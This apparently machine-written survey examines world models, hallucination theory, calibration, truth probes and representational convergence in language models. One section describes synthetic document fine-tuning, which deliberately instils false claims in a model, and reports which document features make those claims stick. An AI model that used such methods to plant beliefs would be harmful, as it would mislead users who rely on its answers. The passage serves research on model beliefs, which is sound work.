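Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace interventions with goals. Their environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the agent can see the current state. In each state, an action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A world model here is an approximation of these transition probabilities. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences.

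The way a robot pursues a goal can reveal a probability. For example, a robot might have a button that opens a door 30% of the time. It achieves its goal if it turns left first and the door then opens at most k times in the next 100 presses, or if it turns right first and the door then opens more than k times. An optimal robot turns right when k is 29 or less and left when k is 30 or more. An observer who varies k can therefore estimate the probability as about 30/100 from the robot's first move alone.

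For a transition with probability p, the error of such an estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence the agent can handle. The failure rate δ limits how far its chance of success falls below the best possible. With p = 0.3 and n = 101, the bound is 0.065 for an optimal agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often as an optimal agent. With p = 0.001, the bound for the optimal agent is 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. Agents with limited horizons may therefore know little about rare transitions.

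Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

They also prove that an agent that only achieves goals about the next step need not contain a world model in this sense. This result is about decisions and doesn't carry over to forecasts, because a network that correctly forecasts the next state from every state and action gives the transition probabilities directly.

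Performing well on goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to interventions. Suppose each state of an environment records both sleep and mood for the same day. To plan, an agent needs only the probability of the next state given the current state and its action, and those probabilities may be compatible with either variable causing the other. To adapt when someone directly changes sleep or mood, the agent needs to know which one causes the other.

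Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can become general without learning a world model. Their theorem supports this for agents that succeed on the goals in the proof, which are unusual. An agent must know the transition probability p roughly to choose correctly for every k, so the goals test for that knowledge almost directly. An agent could be very good at getting through doors but poor at predicting how many times a button will work in 100 presses. The theorem shows that the agent's decisions encode a world model, but Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent plans with it.

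Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot fully observe the state, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The result holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. In the proof, the best strategy is to choose the first action correctly and then move at random, because random movement eventually reaches every state and there is no penalty for taking a long time. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the theorem false.

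The extension also depends on defining goals by the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if goals refer only to observations. When every state looks the same, all states satisfy such a goal equally well, so an optimal agent needs no information about the transitions between them.

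## Language models trained on text that contains errors

Text depends on the world less directly than a photograph does, because it comes through writers who may be mistaken, joking or lying. A language model therefore minimises its log loss by matching its predictions to what people write, including their errors.

Suppose 30% of the web pages that discuss whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis wrongly claim that it does. The best forecast for the next such page gives the false answer a probability of 30%. A model that gave it only 5% would have an expected log loss 0.47 bits higher, so training penalises a model for giving the correct answer more often than its sources do.

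A model that predicts a false statement need not represent it as true. A historian of medicine can predict what a seventeenth-century doctor would write about the four humours without believing any of it. We therefore have to distinguish what a model outputs, what it represents as true, and what is true. The loss assesses only the output, by comparing it with text. A writer's opinions are a hidden state that affects the text, like wear in the factory machine. Tracking those opinions can help a model predict the text, and so can tracking the facts, to the extent that writers' statements depend on them.

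### Misconceptions in larger models

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" in *TruthfulQA* for a false answer that is highly probable in the training text. They expected larger models to produce more of these, because larger models predict text better. Other errors, such as multiplication mistakes, should become rarer.

"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tested language models on 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. The best model, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. In another family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 described what a mirror is, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

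The largest GPT-3 model scored low partly because of how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They tested many on that model and dropped the ones it consistently got right. They also counted "No comment" as truthful, which helps models that give uninformative answers. But larger models did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not avoid the question, and did better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception. Both results support the explanation that the larger models were better at imitating human errors.

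These models are now old. Engineers usually follow pretraining on text with post-training, which rewards answers that people or other models judge to be good. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report that post-training has reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues had recommended such a change because they expected objectives other than imitation to help more than larger models would. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about what a lower prediction loss would achieve by itself.

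### Why minimising log loss favours calibration

Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that predicts well must generate some falsehoods, even if its training text contains none. Their proof relies on calibration, which means, for example, that events given a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues need only a weak form of calibration. Let A be the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Let p(A) be the share of real text that falls in A, and q(A) the total probability that the model gives to A. The model's miscalibration is

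δ = |q(A) − p(A)|

Now multiply the model's probability for every statement in A by a factor s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one. Apart from a constant, the expected log loss becomes

−p(A) ln s + ln( s q(A) + 1 − q(A) )

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is q(A) − p(A). If the slope is not zero, a small change in s lowers the loss. For example, if the model gives A a probability of 60% but only 50% of real text falls in A, setting s to 2/3 corrects the mismatch and lowers the loss by 0.02 nats. A network flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end training with a small δ. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which fits this prediction.

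A model can have a small δ and still predict poorly. For example, a model that gives every possible statement the same probability has a δ of zero.

### Facts that appear only once

Suppose a training text consists of 100 million short question-and-answer exchanges about people's birthdays. Each reply is either the correct date or "I don't know". In 20 million of the exchanges, the reply gives a date for a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text.

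If we removed one exchange at random, there would be a 20% chance that it contained a date missing from the rest. The next exchange from the same source should therefore have roughly a 20% chance of containing a date that is not in the training text. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Good published in 1953 based on an idea of Alan Turing's.

The training text contains no information about these missing dates. To minimise its expected loss, a model has to predict how often the reply will be a date and divide that probability equally among the 365 possibilities. This forecast correctly reflects the lack of information. But when the model samples a date as its reply, that date is wrong 364 times out of 365. About 20% of its replies will therefore be false.

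Kalai and colleagues prove a general bound for arbitrary facts like these. Let N be the number of training examples and S the share of them that give a fact found nowhere else. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ S − 2/(number of wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In the example, the bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% minus the miscalibration. They also describe a calibrated method whose error rate would be at most about 20.1%, so the bound is close to the best possible.

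A model could avoid all these errors by replying "I don't know" about everyone whose birthday it has not seen. But it would give this reply far more often than the text does, so its δ would be about 0.2. Its log loss would also be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to dates that do appear. The model with the lowest log loss is therefore not the one that makes the fewest false statements.

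Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, such as the titles of published articles, or about facts that follow rules, such as sums. If a model invents article titles, the cause must be something else, such as limited capacity.

### Deciding whether a statement is valid

The birthday bound is a special case of a broader result, which relates generating statements to judging them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. In what Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid task, half of the examples are valid statements drawn from real text, and the other half are drawn evenly from E. We can use any language model as a classifier for this task by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If the real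 text contains no errors, then

generation error rate ≥ 2 × (classification error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The classifier can wrongly accept false statements or wrongly reject valid ones. Each false statement it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates these statements at least as often as they appear among the task's errors. Each valid statement it rejects has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they have at most |V|/|E|. But calibration requires the model to assign all the rejected statements together about as much probability as they have in real text, so most of that probability must go to errors. The factor of two appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the task.

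In the birthday example, the classifier rejects the correct dates it has never seen, which make up 20% of the valid examples and so 10% of the whole task. Doubling that 10% gives the 20% error rate again.

The bound also applies when a model cannot represent a distinction. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability after each. If the two openings are equally common, at least half of its completions are wrong. More data would not help, because no trigram model can distinguish the two openings.

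### Assumptions and objections

The birthday theorem assumes that the correct answers are random and independent, and that each can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect the error rate to be higher when the training text contains errors or states facts in many ways. Patterns that connect facts would lower it.

*Innovation* (2026) objects that Kalai and Vempala's framework has no semantic notion of truth, because it counts a statement as a fact if it can occur in the source of the documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The objection is right about what the mathematics covers, since the theorem applies to truth only if we also assume that the text is true, and much real text is false.

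*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that good enough data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination as small as we like. It responds to arguments from computability theory that hallucination is inevitable. Its claim is compatible with the birthday bound, which shrinks when fewer facts appear only once. But Kalai and Vempala point out that in many data sets the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the data set grows.

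In controlled simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the hallucination rate rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and increased its KL divergence from the data, and therefore its loss, but halved its hallucination rate in some cases.

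### Abstaining after pretraining

The theorems do not imply that a finished product must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues note that a question-answer database would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to every question it did not contain. Post-training can also teach a language model to abstain, but this makes the model less calibrated as a predictor of text.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none, guessing raises the expected score even with a 1% chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance is above 75%. They recommend stating the penalty in the question.

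A simple remedy is to have a model answer each factual question twice and abstain if the answers disagree. In a test on four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced the number of wrong answers for every model, but also the number of right ones, so it would lower their positions on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

Newer models still make factual errors, but some now abstain from most of the questions they cannot answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests factual recall with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. In the October 2026 results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 68% of answers correct. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The test defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partial answers.

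The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it got about 59% of questions right and about 5% wrong, and gave no full answer to the rest. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero on the first version of the test, and the best scored 13. The newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so easier questions do not explain the improvement.

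### Scattered errors and consistent ones

A model can give the truth the highest probability merely because errors differ from one another. Suppose half of the published solutions to a problem are correct and the other half are spread evenly over 12 mistakes. The forecast that minimises loss gives the correct solution 50% and each mistake about 4%. A program that outputs the most probable solution will be right, while one that samples from the forecast will be right half the time. Even if only 20% of the solutions were correct, the correct one would still be the most probable, because each mistake would have less than 7%. But if everyone who gets the problem wrong makes the same mistake, that mistake becomes the most probable answer once it is more common than the truth. Popular superstitions are shared mistakes of this kind. For example, people who repeat the one about breaking a mirror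 all say it brings seven years of bad luck.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether networks favour correct answers more than the frequency of those answers in the training text implies. The training text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. Krestnikov added up the probabilities the network gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution the error generator could produce, then calculated the correct solution's share of the total. A network that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution a share of 50%.

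When the errors were random, a network with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of its probability to the correct solution. Smaller networks assigned it less than 50%, partly because they spread some of their probability over wrong solutions that had never occurred in the training text. When all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution's share was slightly below 50% at every network size. Krestnikov attributes this shortfall to the false solutions being shorter. The result was similar for Wikipedia paragraphs when "Japan" replaced every "France" and "Tokyo" replaced every "Paris".

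These results support the hypothesis that correct solutions have an advantage over scattered errors but not over coherent ones. The advantage is small, however, and minimising prediction loss does not guarantee it. Krestnikov measured the 59% on the training problems, where a network with the lowest possible training loss would give each of the two solutions 50%. The advantage therefore comes from how the network learns, since it fitted the random errors less well than the correct solutions.

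Another experiment varied how easily a network could predict which error would appear. The results below are from a network with 474 million parameters, tested on new problems.

| How the training text chose its errors | Correct solution's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a rule too hard for the network to learn | 54.8% |
| By the sum of three digits in the problem | 48.8% |
| By the sum of two digits | 49.2% |
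| By one digit | 43.4% |
| One false rule for every problem | 49.9% |
| No errors in the text | 97.2% |

When one visible digit determined the error, the network gave the correct solution less probability than all the possible errors combined, but more than the specific error that the digit selected. Of the probability assigned to those two answers, the correct solution had 65%. Krestnikov could not tell whether the network had moved towards the false system or its confidence in the right answer had just fallen.

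An earlier version of the paper explained the preference for truth by compression, because a coherent set of falsehoods takes less information to describe than random ones. Krestnikov withdrew this explanation after two experiments, which were designed to confirm it, failed on the stricter measure. One consistent false rule was an exception to the main pattern. It changed only the first multiplication in each solution and left the correct answer with 55.6%, for which Krestnikov has no explanation. All these networks were far smaller than commercial models, and nearly all the evidence comes from artificial mathematics.

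### False beliefs from synthetic documents

Researchers also create coherent falsehoods on purpose. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they use a language model to write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true. They then train a second model to predict these documents. Its loss falls as it learns the claim, just as it would if the claim were true.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) investigated which features of the documents affect how well the model learns a false claim. It started with poor documents that contradicted each other, referred only vaguely to the claim, and contained giveaways such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent and direct about the claim helped much more than making them realistic. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions quoted had little effect, so in this setting at least, the model learned almost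 as much from sources that looked unreliable.

Arguing with a model tests how firmly it holds such beliefs. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared two methods of instilling them. In the first, each of 25 models trained on 10,000 documents about a single false claim, and in the second, a model learned to adopt whatever claims appeared in its prompt. The second method worked better than giving the claims to an ordinary model, but the beliefs did not survive several turns of pushback. Beliefs from document training held up better under the same pressure.

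The comparison shows that fine-tuning can change more than a model's first answer. But a model can defend a claim either because it represents the claim as true or because it has learned to continue a conversation as a supporter of the claim would. Researchers have to look at the model's activations to tell which explanation is correct.

### Probes for true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear probes on language models' activations could separate true statements from false ones. The probes also worked on new kinds of statement, including negated ones. A probe might succeed by picking up differences in wording, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked how well wording alone predicts truth in their data. On most of the data sets, wording predicted truth little better than chance, which suggests that the probes use something the network has computed.

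However, a probe can separate true from false statements without detecting truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements without the word "not". From the fourth layer on, the probes were nearly perfect on such statements. When the statements were negated, probes of layers 4 to 10 classified almost all the true ones as false and almost all the false ones as true. This would happen if those layers represented whether a city and a country belong together, because "Paris is not in France" names a matching pair but is false. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well.

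The probes also transfer poorly between subjects. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on three language models with up to 8 billion parameters. A probe trained on one set of general-knowledge questions worked on others, but probes generally failed on new tasks. The directions for different tasks were close to perpendicular. A probe that identifies correct trivia answers may therefore fail to identify correct answers in biology.

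*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models, so some of these failures may disappear as models improve. But it warns that the probes may not measure truth. It also does not include an editing test like the one on Othello-GPT, so it is unclear whether the models use the information the probes find.

Testing a truth probe is harder than testing a probe for an Othello board, because people have to label the statements as true or false. If everyone who labels them shares a misconception, a probe for what educated people believe will score higher than a probe for truth. Statements that most people get wrong even though the facts are known, like those in *TruthfulQA*, can distinguish the two probes, but nobody can supply such labels for an error that no one has discovered.

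### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola argued in 2024 that as models become larger and better, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that the hypothesis treats images, texts and sounds as partial observations of the same world. To test it, Huh and colleagues checked whether different models place the same items close together. If a vision model represents photographs of a beach and a harbour similarly, a language model should also represent their captions similarly. They found that the representations of more capable language models were more similar to those of vision models.

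Their theoretical argument, which *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) summarises, concerns an idealised contrastive learner, a network trained to recognise which observations occur together. The similarity it gives to two events a and b approaches their pointwise mutual information:

ln( P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

Suppose rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of scenes, and both appear in 8%. Their pointwise mutual information is then ln(0.08/(0.1 × 0.1)), or about 2.1. A learner trained on photographs and one trained on sentences would reach the same value if sentences mentioned rain and umbrellas, separately and together, as often as they appear in scenes. But people write more about plane crashes than about safe landings, so the frequencies in text can differ from those in the world.

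*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* replaces the idealised learner with the family of training methods that includes LeJEPA. It proves that two models trained with these methods reach the same representation, up to a rotation, if their data show the same world and their pairs of views link the same states of that world. Next-word prediction does not use such pairs, which may be why language models' representations only partly match those of vision models.

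Later tests give the hypothesis qualified support. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that more capable language models agree more closely with vision models, as long as the captions are clean and informative. But a vision model and a language model agree much less than two models of the same kind do. The paper also warns that a network's depth and width can distort the usual measures of similarity. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Gröger and colleagues argued the same year that some of the apparent convergence may come from chance correlations, which become more numerous as models grow.

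Researchers also disagree about how much detail the models share. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) objects that most of the evidence is coarse correlations across whole data sets, which may hide disagreement about small differences in context. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models agree on subtle distinctions, in line with human judgments. Both can be right, since two models may agree on many fine distinctions and still differ on others.

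*The Concept of Representation in ML* raises a philosophical difficulty about what a network represents. Suppose a pattern of activity appears whenever a network sees a fox, and also when it sees certain dogs from behind. The pattern could represent foxes and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent "a fox or such a dog" and always be right. The pattern alone does not settle which, and neither does finding the same pattern in a second network. The paper suggests looking at how a network uses its representations in a task.

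Even full convergence between models would not guarantee accuracy, because two language models trained on the same superstition can agree about it perfectly. Agreement between a vision model and a language model is better evidence, because photographs do not depend on what people have written. But it is evidence only about what photographs show, and a photograph of a broken mirror does not show whether seven years of bad luck will follow.
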